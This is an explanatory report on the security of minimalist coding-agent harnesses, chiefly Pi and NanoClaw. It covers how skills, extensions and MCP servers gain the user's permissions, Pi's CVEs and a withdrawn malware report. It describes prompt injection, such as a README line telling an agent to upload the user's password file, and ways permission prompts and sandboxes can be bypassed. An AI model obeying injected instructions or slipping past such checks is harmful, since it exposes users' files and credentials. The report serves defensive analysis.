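# Minimalist agent harnesses and the security of user-added skills, plugins and MCP servers

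## What a small agent core leaves to its user

An agent harness is the program around a language model that gives the model tools, runs its commands and manages its context, the text the model receives at each step. The core of a harness is the part that its maintainers ship and every user runs. Developers of a minimalist harness deliberately keep the core small so that one person can read all of it, and leave most functions to add-ons that users choose. One example is Pi, which has a four-tool core and add-ons that run with the user's permissions.

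An add-on can be a skill (a folder of instructions for the model, often with scripts), an extension or plugin (program code loaded into the harness), or an MCP server (a separate program that offers tools to the agent through the Model Context Protocol). Many add-ons come from a public catalogue called a registry or marketplace.

One person can check an agent core that is small enough for one person to read. The rest of the installation may not be any safer, though, because somebody still has to check the add-ons, and a smaller core leaves more of the agent's functions to them.

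### One turn of the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other harnesses follow much the same pattern. When a user asks for a diagram to be added to a project's README file, the harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of the available tools with their descriptions, and the conversation so far. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this shell command to print the README". The harness runs the command, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The turn ends when the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call. A single turn can include hundreds of tool calls.

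The harness, not the model, accesses files, with the rights of the operating-system account that started it. A tool call can therefore usually do anything the user could do at the keyboard.

The loop is also short, which makes small cores possible. *Around the Loop*, a developer's account of writing a harness in Python, reduces it to calling the model, checking for tool calls, executing them and repeating. An earlier version by the same developer had only a shell tool but was surprisingly capable. A maintainer can build in or leave out everything around the loop, including saved sessions, permissions and support for several model providers.

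### How add-ons attach, and with what authority

Skills are added to an agent through its prompt. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes a skill as a folder containing a SKILL.md file, which begins with a name and a short description. At startup the agent loads only the names and descriptions. If a description fits the task, the model reads the full file, then any other files it needs. These instructions can only influence how the agent uses the authority it already has, and the model may ignore them. A skill can also include scripts, which the model can run without first loading them into its context. Anthropic's example is a Python script that extracts the form fields from a PDF. Such a script runs as an ordinary program with whatever rights the shell tool has, even if neither the model nor a user watching the conversation has seen its code.

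Extensions attach to the agent loop. In the harness that *Around the Loop* describes, an extension can add tools, change messages before they reach the model, block a tool call before it runs and rewrite the result afterwards. None of this relies on the model following instructions, so extensions are equally well suited to enforcing safety rules and to carrying out attacks. Code that runs inside the harness has the harness's permissions, so it can open a file or a network connection directly, without any tool call that the user might notice.

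An MCP server runs as a separate program. Anthropic introduced the protocol in November 2024, and the current specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026) is dated 28 July 2026. The harness lists the server's tools in the prompt beside its own, forwards the model's calls to the server and appends the results. A remote server can reach only what the harness sends it and the accounts the user has connected to it. A local server runs on the user's machine, and the Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warn that it has the same privileges as the client that launched it. It can use those privileges without a call from the model. Even a large harness may not restrict them. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides, and that tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits.

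### Prompt injection

The model receives everything in its prompt as text, whoever wrote it. Prompt injection occurs when the model obeys text in a file, page or message that its user did not write. For example, a README could contain a line telling any AI agent to upload the user's password file. Once the harness has appended the README to the prompt, only the model's training can stop it from making a tool call to carry out that instruction.

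Harness developers label the parts of a prompt. Codex, for example, gives each item a role, such as system, developer or user, which indicates how much weight its content should have. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) regards such labels as an overlay on a technology that "inherently does not distinguish between" instructions and data. The NCSC's post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* compares the model to a confused deputy, a privileged program that a less privileged attacker tricks into acting on the attacker's behalf. Programmers can prevent SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs hostile input as a command, by sending the command and the data separately. According to The Record, the post's author saw a good chance that prompt injection will never have a comparable fix. That leaves managing the risk through careful design and operation, which might mean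 using the models for less.

A small core is still exposed to prompt injection, because the attack does not need a bug in the harness. Even a core with no bugs would run an injected command just as it runs the user's own. Add-ons give injected text more places to enter, since skill and tool descriptions are in the prompt from the start and every tool result is added later.

### Review, permission prompts and isolation

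Users and vendors have three main kinds of protection against a bad add-on or an injected command, and they fail in different ways.

Review means that someone reads the add-on before it runs. Anthropic recommends installing skills only from trusted sources and thoroughly auditing any others, including the bundled files, the code they depend on, and any instructions or code that connect the agent to outside network addresses. This is sensible advice, but it is a lot of work, and the user has to do it. An audit also covers only the version that was reviewed, so it may no longer apply once the author changes the add-on.

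With a permission prompt, the harness asks the user to approve an action before carrying it out. Because the prompt comes at the moment of action, it can catch an injected command that no review of add-ons would have found. But it covers only actions that pass through the harness, and it protects users only as far as they understand what they are approving. Under the MCP guidance, for example, a client that offers one-click setup of local servers must show the exact command it is about to run, without truncation, and get explicit approval. That command may be little more than the name of a package to download and start, which doesn't tell the user what the package does.

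Isolation means that the operating system, a container or a virtual machine limits what a program can reach. *Around the Loop* distinguishes permissions, which determine whether a call runs, from sandboxing, which limits the damage the call can do. Isolation works even if nobody has understood the add-on. The MCP guidance requires the consent dialog but only recommends a sandbox.

Isolation does not control what an add-on does with the access its user grants. An add-on that summarises e-mail needs to read the e-mail, and if it also has an open network connection, it can send the e-mail elsewhere. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines "confinement" as allowing a borrowed program to have access to data while ensuring that it cannot release the information. Most add-ons are borrowed programs in this sense, and a container that hides the rest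 of the disk but leaves the network open does not confine them.

### Two claims about a small core

People who call a small core safer may mean that the core itself has fewer flaws, or that the whole installation is safer, add-ons included. The arguments for the first claim are old and good, but they are easily mistaken for support for the second.

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, listed eight design principles for protecting information on shared computers. One of them, "economy of mechanism", is to keep the design as simple and small as possible. They reasoned that users notice a broken print function but not an unwanted path to someone else's files, because they don't try such paths in normal use. Finding these paths takes line-by-line inspection, which requires a small design. A core that one person can read is small enough to inspect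 this way, and it is reasonable to claim that it has fewer flaws of its own, other things being equal.

Saltzer and Schroeder, however, were writing about protection mechanisms, the parts of a system that decide who may do what. A small harness that checks nothing is not a protection mechanism. Two of their other principles describe what such a mechanism must do. "Complete mediation" requires checking authority on every access to every object. "Least privilege" requires every program and every user to operate with the fewest rights the job needs, which limits the damage from an error and reduces the number of programs to audit. An extension that runs inside the harness under the user's account meets neither requirement, because the harness does not check the extension's file accesses and the extension has rights to everything the user owns.

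They also wrote that mechanisms that prevent mistakes are useful, but those that someone can deliberately bypass "have little value in providing protection". Some of the guards that users add to small harnesses prevent mistakes but can be bypassed. For example, one of the extensions in *Around the Loop* rejects calls to the write and edit tools on protected paths. This stops a model that uses those tools on the wrong folder by mistake, but it doesn't stop a shell command that writes to the same place unless another rule covers the shell.

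### Where a microkernel stands

In some operating systems, a small core does protect users from the software they add. The kernel is the part of an operating system that runs in the processor's privileged mode, with unrestricted control of the machine. The Linux kernel also contains the file systems, network code and device drivers, and has about 20 million lines of code. *The seL4 Microkernel* (Heiser, 2025) puts the seL4 kernel at about ten thousand lines. That is small enough that its developers could produce a machine-checked proof that the code meets its specification. The article *seL4* describes that work and reports that the kernel then had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembler.

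The file systems and drivers now run as ordinary programs, each in its own sandbox, and can call one another only through channels that the kernel enforces. If an attacker takes over the file server, the damage stays inside its sandbox, whereas in Linux it extends to the whole system. Heiser cites his own group's study of known critical Linux compromises, which found that a microkernel design would have eliminated 29% of them and reduced another 55% below critical. The remaining 16% would have stayed critical, so even a microkernel gives only partial protection.

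In Heiser's example, Alice has downloaded an untrusted program and wants it to process one file. On seL4, she starts it with two capabilities, which are tokens that each grant specific rights to one object. One lets the program read the input file, and the other lets it write an output file. The program can access nothing else, because every operation on a system object requires a capability, which the kernel checks, and the hardware prevents the program from bypassing the kernel. This guarantee holds only if the system is configured correctly. If Alice had given the program a capability to her whole home folder, the kernel would have let the program use it.

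A minimalist harness resembles a microkernel in having a small core and replaceable services, but its core usually runs beside its add-ons, not beneath them. An extension shares the core's process, and a local MCP server gets files from the operating system without going through the harness. The seL4 developers reduce how much the rest of the system has to trust a driver by keeping it out of the kernel and in a sandbox. Moving a function from a harness's core into an extension makes the core smaller, but the user still trusts just as much code. A harness can rely on the operating system for the isolation a microkernel provides, as NanoClaw, a small core that runs agents in containers, sets out to do. The container then provides the protection, and the size of the core matters because somebody has to be confident that it sets up the container correctly.

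Heiser acknowledges that the services missing from a small system "must come from somewhere", and that porting or writing them is significant work. Users of a small harness have the same problem, and most of them solve it by installing other people's code.

### Counting the trusted code

Security engineers call the part of a system that has to work correctly for the system to be secure its trusted computing base. For an agent installation the same idea gives a simple sum:

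trusted code = core + add-ons + the add-ons' dependencies − whatever isolation confines

Trusted code is all code that could harm the user if it were faulty or hostile. "Trusted" describes the user's exposure, not the author's reliability. The total includes the written instructions in a skill, since the model can turn them into commands. It excludes the operating system and any container software, which also need to work but underlie large and small harnesses alike.

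In a hypothetical agent, the core has 4,000 lines and the user has installed fifteen add-ons of 1,500 lines each, with no dependencies and no isolation. The add-ons make up 22,500 of the 26,500 lines of trusted code, or 85%. If the maintainer halved the core, the trusted code would shrink by less than 8%, to 24,500 lines. If the user instead isolated twelve of the add-ons completely, it would shrink by 68%, to 8,500 lines. The second reduction is an upper limit, because real isolation is seldom complete and an isolated add-on can still misuse whatever the user gives it.

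Line count is a crude measure, and it doesn't show how many people are involved. A single vendor could ship the same 26,500 lines as one large core, whereas the fifteen add-ons may have fifteen authors, each with an account that an attacker could steal. If each account had a 1% chance of being compromised in a given year (again an invented figure), independently of the rest, the chance of at least one compromise would be 1 − 0.99¹⁵, or about 14%. A vendor with one well-guarded release process might have a lower risk, but it is also a far more attractive target, so the comparison could go either way.

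### Four tasks, and what "shifted" means

An installation's security burden is the work of reviewing, restricting, updating and repairing its software, plus any loss when that work fails. These four tasks can be used to compare installations as different as a skill registry, a browser with extensions and a project built on npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages.

Review means reading and testing an add-on before anyone runs it. Restriction means limiting what an add-on can do once it is running, including through permission prompts and isolation. Updating includes deciding whether a new version reaches the user automatically or only after someone has looked at it. Either choice carries risk, because the channel that delivers a security fix can also deliver a supply-chain attack, one that arrives through software the user chose to install. Detection with repair means noticing that something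 has gone wrong, removing the add-on, replacing stolen passwords and telling the other people who installed it. This last task depends on records, but the US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), reports that many MCP implementations keep minimal logs or none.

A user, a maintainer, a registry, an add-on's author or an operating-system vendor can do any of these tasks, and sometimes nobody does. To say that a burden has "shifted" to users is therefore to make a comparison, which means little unless one names the alternative in which another party does the work. If a user installs an extension for a function that a large harness has built in, the review has moved from the vendor to the user compared with that harness, but the user may have less to do than if they had written the function alone. Moving from Codex to a small harness without a sandbox shifts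 little of the task of restricting a local MCP server, because the Codex sandbox did not cover that server.

The July 2026 revision of MCP moved critical security responsibilities from the protocol to developers and platform operators, according to SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges*. The revision dropped the protocol-level session, and a server that needs to remember something between calls can now issue its own handle, which the model passes back as an argument. Whoever writes that server has to make sure that a stranger cannot guess or reuse the handle.

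## Pi, a four-tool core whose add-ons run with the user's permissions

Pi is an open-source coding agent that runs in a terminal. Mario Zechner wrote it after several months of using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, left him frustrated. In *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent* (Zechner, 2025), he writes that Claude Code had turned into a "spaceship" and that he had no use for four-fifths of its functions. Its standing instructions and tools changed with every release, which changed the model's behaviour. His rule for Pi was to build only what he needed.

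Pi was downloaded from npm 2.7 million times in the latest full week counted by 18 October 2026, according to Amplifying, a website that compiles usage figures for AI tools.

### Four tools and a short prompt

Pi's core gives the model four tools. "Read" returns the contents of a file, "write" creates or overwrites one, "edit" replaces an exact passage, and "bash" runs any shell command. A few read-only search tools are off by default, and a user who wants the model to read files but not change them can start Pi with only the reading tools. Pi's system prompt, the standing instructions that open every session, fits on one screen. Together with the tool definitions, it takes up less than 1,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. Bader's encyclopedia entry *Pi*, updated in November 2026, still gives that figure.

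Zechner left out to-do lists, a planning mode, sub-agents, background commands and MCP. He mostly objects that such features hide things or add state to track. A sub-agent is a second agent that the first one starts for part of a job. He calls it "a black box within a black box" because the user cannot see what it does. A Pi user who wants a plan asks the model to write one to a file, where both can read and change it.

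Zechner defends minimalism because he wants to control what goes into the model's context, and he complains that other harnesses insert text there without showing it in their interface. To check that a small core was enough, he ran Pi with Claude Opus 4.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks for terminal agents, with five trials per task. He also points to Terminus 2, the benchmark team's own agent, which gives the model only a terminal session and still performs competitively with more elaborate products. This is evidence that a small harness can do the work. Zechner does not claim that the small core improves security, and his remarks on the subject suggest otherwise.

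Visibility helps a little with security, since a user who can inspect everything the model receives is more likely to spot an injected instruction, provided they are looking at the time. The 1,000 tokens cover only the prompt. Even in 2025, Pi consisted of four packages, with its own terminal interface and a layer that translates between model providers, so a user could read the whole prompt in a minute and still not have read most of the code.

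### Zechner's case against permission checks

Pi has no permission prompts. The model can read any file and run any command the user can, and no second model screens commands for malicious content. Zechner calls this "YOLO mode" and describes the protections in other coding agents as "mostly security theater".

He argues that an agent that can read private data, run code and use the network can steal data, whether or not a hostile instruction in a file causes it to. Blocking one command leaves countless other ways to do this with code. Cutting off the network would work but, in his view, would make the agent mostly useless, and a list of permitted domains can be worked around. He adds that users switch the prompts off anyway to get work done. Since nobody can solve the problem, he says, "pi just gives in". He advises anyone uncomfortable with that to run Pi in a container or choose another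 tool.

This is a strong argument against relying on prompts to stop an attacker, and it agrees with Saltzer and Schroeder's remark about mechanisms that someone can deliberately bypass. It is a weaker argument for having no prompts at all, since a prompt can still catch an honest mistake. Zechner gives no figures for how many users switch prompts off.

The three abilities also come in degrees. An agent in a container with one project folder and no passwords can still run code and use the network, but there is much less to steal. Zechner implicitly accepts this by recommending a container. So his argument counts against prompts but not against isolation, which Pi's users have to set up themselves.

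In the release notes for version 0.11.7, an early release, Pi's *News* lists a fixed vulnerability that had let the read tool open files outside the working folder and its parents. The current documentation, by contrast, describes the working folder as only a starting point, and commands can reach any path that the user's account can.

### Letting the agent write its own add-ons

A four-tool agent needs add-ons for most things beyond editing and running code, and users can have the agent write these instead of installing strangers' work. Armin Ronacher, a programmer who uses Pi almost exclusively and has since worked on its code, argues for this approach in *Pi* (2026). He writes that the whole idea is that a user who wants a new function asks the agent to extend itself instead of downloading something. Pi ships with documentation and examples for the model to read, and it can reload an extension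 while running, so the agent can repeatedly write, test and correct its own extensions. OpenClaw, a personal agent built from Pi's components, follows the same idea.

In Ronacher's installation, the agent wrote a local issue tracker, a review command modelled on the one in Codex, and a command that gathers the questions in the agent's last reply into a form. It also wrote a skill that replaced all his browser-automation tools. He uses many skills, none of them downloaded, and throws them away when he no longer needs them.

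This removes the risks of a hostile publisher, a stolen author account, and an update that makes a good add-on harmful. An add-on that does only what one person wants can also be shorter than a general one, and deleting unused add-ons reduces the amount of trusted code.

That leaves new code that perhaps nobody has read. Ronacher says of his extensions that "none of this was written by me". A private extension runs with the same rights as a public package, but it has no other users who might notice a flaw and report it, and it will never appear in an advisory. The invented installation from the previous section has fifteen add-ons of 1,500 lines each. If the agent rewrote them all, the user would no longer depend on fifteen publishers but would have 22,500 lines to read alone, unless the new versions were much shorter.

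An agent that writes its own extensions is still exposed to outside content. Ronacher suggests showing the agent someone else's extension and asking for a similar one with changes. The model then reads a stranger's files, which could contain an injected instruction. The code it writes may also import packages from npm. Ronacher seems aware of this second risk, since his review command flags newly added dependencies.

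The best objection comes from Zechner himself. *pi* (Willison, 2026), a series of weblog posts, quotes a March 2026 essay in which he warns that a human programmer can introduce only so many errors in a day, whereas agents' small errors accumulate faster than anyone notices. He recommends limiting the code an agent generates each day to what its user can review. He was writing about whole codebases, and the limit is easier to keep for extensions of a few hundred lines, but it still applies to them. An agent-written extension is a better choice than a downloaded one if its user reads it, but much of its appeal is that the user doesn't have to read the code.

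### What the security page leaves to the user

According to Pi's current security page, extensions run inside the Pi process, and programs that Pi starts, such as language servers and package installers, have the same permissions as Pi. The page advises users to treat the model's commands as untrusted and to limit the files, credentials and network services that Pi can reach. Watching the transcript and reviewing changes may help, but neither "creates a security boundary" as the maintainers use the term, and approving a project doesn't create one either.

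Pi's maintainers document four ways to build an isolation boundary and leave users to choose one and set it up. Pi's isolation guide compares them by what each one isolates and where it keeps the model's API key.

| Method | What runs inside | The model provider's key |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Docker container | Pi, its tools and all extensions | The user passes it into the container |
| Docker Sandboxes | Pi, its tools and all extensions | It stays outside, and a proxy inserts it into requests |
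| Nvidia's OpenShell | Pi, its tools and all extensions | The user's policy controls it |
| Gondolin, a small virtual machine | Only the built-in tools and the user's own shell commands | A stored key stays outside, but commands can see one set as an environment variable |

The second column matters most for add-ons. With Gondolin, Pi stays on the host. Tools that other extensions add also run there, unless their code sends the work into the virtual machine. Gondolin therefore protects a user from a bad command from the model but not from a bad extension. The other three also enclose the extensions.

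Even then, the user has to decide what to put inside. The guide's recipe for plain Docker gives the container write access to the project folder and keeps Pi's settings and credentials in a storage volume that persists between runs. The recipe doesn't limit network access, so a hostile extension in that container could send out the project and the provider's key, though it could not read the rest of the disk. The guide advises restricting network destinations, but the user has to set that up.

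According to the security page, the maintainers generally do not treat prompt injection, the lack of a built-in sandbox, or the behaviour of user-installed extensions or skills as vulnerabilities. They accept a report on one of these only if it demonstrates a way around a privilege boundary, or access that the local user did not already have.

This position is coherent, because maintainers cannot be responsible for code they neither wrote nor chose. It also means that hardly anything a hostile extension does could qualify as a vulnerability, since the extension starts with all of the user's permissions and has no boundary left to cross. A short list of advisories for Pi therefore doesn't show that its add-ons rarely do harm. Someone who finds a malicious add-on has to report it to npm, a security company or other users.

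### Project trust, step by step

The maintainers do ask one question on the user's behalf. A folder of code that someone downloads can contain its own Pi settings and extensions, and without a check these would load as soon as the user started Pi there. Project trust is that check. It works in this order:

1. Pi reads one setting from the project, the place to store session records, before it makes any decision about trust.
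2. Pi looks for protected resources. These include project settings, MCP servers, extensions, skills, prompt templates, themes and files that replace or extend the system prompt. If it finds none, it asks nothing.
3. If the user started Pi with a flag that approves or refuses the project, the flag decides.
4. Otherwise the user's own extensions may decide. The first one that returns yes or no settles the matter.
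5. If no extension decides, Pi applies the saved decision for this folder or for the nearest parent folder that has one.
6. If there is no saved decision, Pi follows the user's general setting, which is to ask unless the user has changed it. In an automated run, where Pi cannot ask, that setting makes it skip the protected resources.

Two of these steps can remove the question without the user noticing. A decision for a parent folder covers everything beneath it, so a user who trusts the folder that holds all their projects also trusts anything they later download into it. An extension that always answers yes has the same effect. A hostile extension would gain nothing by doing this, since it already has the user's rights, but one meant only for convenience could let in other people's code.

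If the user declines to trust a project, Pi withholds the protected resources but still loads the session setting from the first step. It also loads context files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, in which developers leave instructions for coding agents, unless the user has turned context loading off. These files go straight into the prompt, so a stranger's instructions can reach a model that has a shell even though the user has just refused to trust the project. The release notes for Pi 0.79.0, which introduced the check, included "instructions" among the things it would hold back, so a user who remembers those notes could expect more protection than the current documentation describes.

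The decision to trust or decline a project also doesn't change what tools can do afterwards. Either way, the bash tool can read every file the user can.

### Flaws in the code that loads add-ons

Before version 0.79.0, Pi loaded extensions from a project folder during normal startup without the user's approval. An attacker who controlled a repository could therefore run code on the machine of anyone who opened Pi in it. Positive Technologies' *Pi loads project-local extensions without approval* (2026) describes the flaw, CVE-2026-54325. The maintainers received the report on 25 May 2026 and released the fix, project trust, on 8 June.

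The flaw has a severity score of 4.4 out of 10, which seems low for code that could read a user's files and credentials and send them anywhere. According to the advisory, an attack requires the user to start Pi in an untrusted repository and crosses no privilege boundary. The score therefore reflects the same view of extensions as the security policy. For a developer who often tries other people's repositories, the practical risk was probably higher than the score suggests. Positive Technologies also repeats the maintainers' warning that the new prompt is not a sandbox and does not make an untrusted repository safe.

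The second flaw, CVE-2026-54328, scores 7.3. Pi lets users try an extension for a single session without installing it. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-54328* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, Pi stored these temporary downloads in a predictable place that other accounts on a shared Linux machine could write to, so one user could get their code loaded into another user's session. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-50494* (2026) lists build servers, the login machines of computing clusters and shared development machines as most at risk. The flaw hardly matters on a laptop with one user. Its score is higher because it does cross a boundary between accounts.

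Paul Urian and Cosmin Alexa of the security company CrowdStrike reported the flaw on 29 May, according to Corgea's *Pi Agent* (2026), and the maintainers released a fix on 4 June. Pi had moved to a new package name by then, so some users needed more than an ordinary update to get the fix. Positive Technologies advises users of the old package, which has the flaw from version 0.50.0 on, to switch to the new one.

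Both flaws are in the code that finds and loads add-ons. An earlier code-injection flaw, from April 2026, is in the function that discovers extensions and has a severity of 5.3. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5556* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, notes that the vendor did not respond to the person who reported it. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Earendil-Works/Pi-Coding-Agent package* (2026) lists only four flaws: the two that the maintainers fixed in June and two elsewhere in the core. Of the latter two, one could expose stored credentials to other users of the same machine, and the other let unsafe links into exported session pages.

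Three of these five flaws concern the loading of add-ons. Five is too few for statistics, but the pattern makes sense, because a maintainer who leaves most functions to add-ons still has to write the code that finds them, downloads them and decides which ones to run. Any add-on this code runs gets the user's full permissions. The fix for the first flaw also made the core larger by adding project trust, a protection mechanism that Pi had lacked.

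### How the core grew

Zechner wrote in 2025 that "pi does not and will not support MCP". His reason was that MCP servers use too many tokens. Playwright MCP, a popular server for controlling a browser, added 21 tools and 13,700 tokens of descriptions to every session, and Chrome DevTools MCP added 26 tools and 18,000 tokens. From these and similar cases, he estimated that 7 to 9% of the context would be lost before any work began. He preferred small command-line programs with a README that the model reads when it needs them.

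Users wanted MCP anyway, and some wrote adapters. Pi 0.99.0 then added MCP support to the core. Parallel, a company that sells an MCP server, dates the release to 29 September 2026 in its guide *Does Pi support MCP?* (2026). Pi's *Changelog* describes the feature as a built-in extension that users can disable for all projects or for one. The same release added "codemode", a tool that lets the model call other tools by writing a short JavaScript program. By default, the model finds MCP tools through these programs, which keeps the tools' descriptions out of the prompt.

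This largely answers Zechner's objection about tokens, though some overhead remains. Version 1.0.0 cut a request with codemode active from about 5,300 tokens to 3,300, still more than three times the original prompt. Codemode runs its programs in a sandbox, but they can call Pi's ordinary tools, which have the user's full rights.

Before September, a user who wanted MCP had to trust a stranger's adapter. Pi's maintainers now write and repair that code. This lightens the security burden for users who want MCP but adds to it for others, because everyone now receives the code, including people who liked Pi for not having MCP. Users still choose their own MCP servers and bear the risk, though Pi at least waits until the user has trusted a project before using the servers that come with it.

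Version 1.0.1 also stopped pinning Pi's indirect dependencies, the packages that its own dependencies rely on, for people who install Pi from npm. Pinning fixes the exact version of each package, so that every user gets the same code the developer tested. The project's own installer still pins everything, and Pi's update command recommends that installer to people who installed through npm.

The maintainers did this so that programmers who build their own software on Pi can replace a dependency, for instance one with a known flaw, without waiting for a new release of Pi. However, a hostile release of an indirect dependency can now reach a fresh npm installation without any action by Pi's maintainers, who may not even know about it. Two people who install the same version of Pi on the same day may therefore run different code, depending on which command they typed. The isolation guide's own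 Docker recipe uses npm, but it partly offsets the risk by turning off the scripts that packages can run during installation and by keeping whatever is installed inside the container.

### A catalogue of 5,506 packages

Pi's *Package Catalog* listed 5,506 packages on 19 November 2026. A package can contain extensions, skills, prompt templates and themes. In an earlier copy of the catalogue, only 260 of 5,345 entries had the skills label. The catalogue draws on npm, and according to Pi's documentation, any npm package is eligible if its author adds a certain keyword. The documentation mentions no review before a package appears. Each package's page has a security note that warns that packages can execute code and influence the agent, and recommends reviewing the source before installing.

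How much work that would be depends on the package. Of the 331 entries that match a search for "mcp", the most downloaded is an adapter with 2.2 million downloads a month. This package, *pi-mcp-adapter* (nicopreme, 2026), has 13 dependencies and takes up 4.8 megabytes, so few of the people who install it can have read it all. Add-ons can also replace built-in features of the core. On installation, the adapter switches off Pi's own MCP support in the user's settings and takes its place.

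Adopting the adapter may be a reasonable trade, since the user gains protections that the core lacks but has to trust another author's future releases. According to the adapter's own comparison, the built-in version starts every enabled server at the beginning of each session and keeps it running, while the adapter starts a server on first use and stops it after ten idle minutes. Local servers have the user's privileges, so running fewer of them reduces exposure. The adapter also stores sign-in tokens in the operating system's keychain instead of a plain file, as the built-in version does, and can ask the user before a risky tool runs. These are the adapter author's claims about a competing product, but they are specific enough to check.

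Users can keep a package at one version by specifying that version when they install it. The install command shown in the catalogue doesn't include a version, so a package installed with it can change at the next update.

Some add-ons supply the missing protection. *@sysid/pi-sandbox* (sysid, 2026) describes an extension that uses the operating system to confine shell commands and separately checks the paths that the built-in file tools try to access. The separate check is needed because those tools run inside the Pi process, which a sandbox around the shell does not cover. An earlier sandbox extension from Pi's own repository covered only the shell. When sysid's extension blocks a write or an unknown network address, it asks the user whether to allow it, which brings back the permission prompts that Zechner left out. It does not cover tools from other extensions. *pi-container-sandbox* (thegreataxios,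 2026) describes what it calls a personal extension, which runs the four basic tools in a Docker container without the user's home folder or SSH keys.

Both protect the user more from the model than from other add-ons, which run in the same Pi process as the sandbox extension. Both are also add-ons by individual authors, so users have to review them too. Since version 0.86.0, if an extension that handles the user's own shell commands hits an error, Pi stops the command instead of running it unprotected.

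The two add-ons had only 114 and 269 downloads a month, against 2.2 million for the MCP adapter. This suggests that people visit the catalogue for functions and seldom for protection. It doesn't show that Pi's users work without isolation, because a person who runs all of Pi in Docker needs no such add-on, and the catalogue has other packages with some form of sandbox.

Users can also install an extension to help review packages. pkgstats' *pi-marketplace* describes one that searches for Pi packages, checks their metadata, scans their source code for suspicious keywords and asks for confirmation before installing anything. A keyword scan is quick, but it can find only the keywords its author thought to include.

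### A malware report and its withdrawal

A Pi package called betteragents-pi was reported as malware on 20 May 2026, but the report was withdrawn six days later. OSV's *MAL-2026-4397* (2026) credits the finding to Amazon Inspector, a commercial scanning service. The package offered tools for analysing and testing code through OpenRouter, which passes requests to many different models. It sent the user's code, prompts and access key to an address ending in ".io", whereas OpenRouter's real address, according to the report, ends in ".ai".

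Amazon's analysts left open whether somebody had set up the address to steal credentials or was running a different service under a similar name. They argued that the harm to users was the same either way. OSV's entry gives no reason for the withdrawal, so the package can't be counted as confirmed malware, but it hasn't been cleared either.

A reviewer of this package would have had to notice two wrong letters in an otherwise ordinary address, which the package's instructions also used. An outside company raised the alarm, and an outside database published the report and then withdrew it. A user who acted on the first report would have deleted the package and replaced the access key, and would have learned of the withdrawal only by checking the database again.

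### How many add-ons people install

There seem to be no published figures on how many add-ons a typical Pi user has. The catalogue counts downloads per package, not packages per user. In November the MCP adapter had about 605,000 downloads a week. That is 15% of Pi's own average of 4 million a week, which Amplifying calculated over four weeks to mid-October. This percentage doesn't show what share of users have the adapter, because the periods differ and a download may be an update or an automated build rather than a new user. Amplifying's count also covers only npm, so it misses everyone who used the project's own installer.

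Users vary widely in how much they add to Pi. Ronacher has "quite a few" skills and loads one extra tool. Willison quotes another developer, Georgi Gerganov, who runs Pi with "everything stripped" and a short prompt of his own. The core is nearly all of the trusted code in Gerganov's setup, so its size matters much more there than it does for someone with a dozen packages from the catalogue. Nobody has counted which kind of user is more common.

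## NanoClaw, a small core that runs agents in containers

NanoClaw is an open-source personal assistant that people message through chat apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. Gavriel Cohen, a developer who had spent seven years at the website builder Wix, released it on 31 January 2026, according to VentureBeat. Cohen kept NanoClaw small so that users could check it before giving it access to their messages and accounts, whereas Zechner kept Pi small to control what the model receives. NanoClaw also runs every agent in a container, which Pi users have to set up themselves if they want one.

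NanoClaw starts an existing coding agent rather than implementing its own agent loop. The default agent is Claude, run through Anthropic's Agent SDK, and NanoClaw manages the chats, schedules and permissions around it.

### Why Cohen built it

Cohen and his brother were building a marketing agency and used OpenClaw to manage sales. He told the podcast Software Engineering Daily that it quickly started to do the work of an employee, sending morning briefings and reminders about deals. While debugging, he saw in the logs that OpenClaw had saved every message from all his WhatsApp groups and contacts in plain text, although he had added it to only one group. The usual unofficial way of connecting a program to WhatsApp gives it access to the whole account, so only the program's own code can limit that access.

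*Don't trust AI agents* (Cohen, 2026), an essay dated 28 February, argues for containing agents instead of checking their commands. By default, OpenClaw relied on allowlists and confirmation prompts, and Cohen expects a hostile agent to find ways around them. OpenClaw also offered a Docker sandbox, but users had to switch it on, and all of a user's agents then shared one container.

He argues that most open-source projects must stay small enough for outsiders to read. Chromium has more than 35 million lines, he writes, but people trust Google's review processes, and most open-source projects have nothing comparable. He did not believe that anyone had reviewed OpenClaw's 400,000 lines.

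NanoClaw makes a stronger case for a small core than Pi does, because its core enforces limits on which folders a container can access and which chats can reach an agent. The core is therefore a protection mechanism in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense, and a flaw in it could let an agent escape its container.

### One message, to the container and back

Suppose a colleague in a Telegram group asks the assistant to e-mail a customer about a late payment. The host process, a single program that runs outside the containers, receives the message and checks whether it knows the chat and whether the sender may use the agent. If the chat is new, the host asks an administrator before any agent sees the text. Messaging the bot is the easiest way to deliver a prompt injection, according to NanoClaw's *Security model*.

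The host then writes the message to a small database file that serves as the agent's inbox. If no container is running for that session, the host starts one. According to NanoClaw's *Container lifecycle*, the container gets the session's own folder, a workspace shared by all sessions of the same agent group, and read-only program code. The user's home folder and SSH keys stay outside the container. The agent's configuration is also read-only, so the agent cannot give itself more access by editing it.

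Inside the container, a short program polls the inbox and passes the message to Claude, which can run any command there. Claude needs access to Gmail to send the e-mail, but the container holds no Gmail token. Some tools cannot start without a credential file, so they get one with a placeholder. The request leaves through the credential vault's proxy. By default, the vault is a separate product called OneCLI Agent Vault. It recognises Gmail's address, replaces the placeholder with the real token and forwards the request. An attacker who controls the agent can use the account through the vault but cannot copy the token and use it elsewhere.

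Claude's reply goes into a second database file, the outbox. The host reads it from there and posts it to the Telegram group. If the agent then does nothing for about half an hour, the host stops the container, but the workspace is kept.

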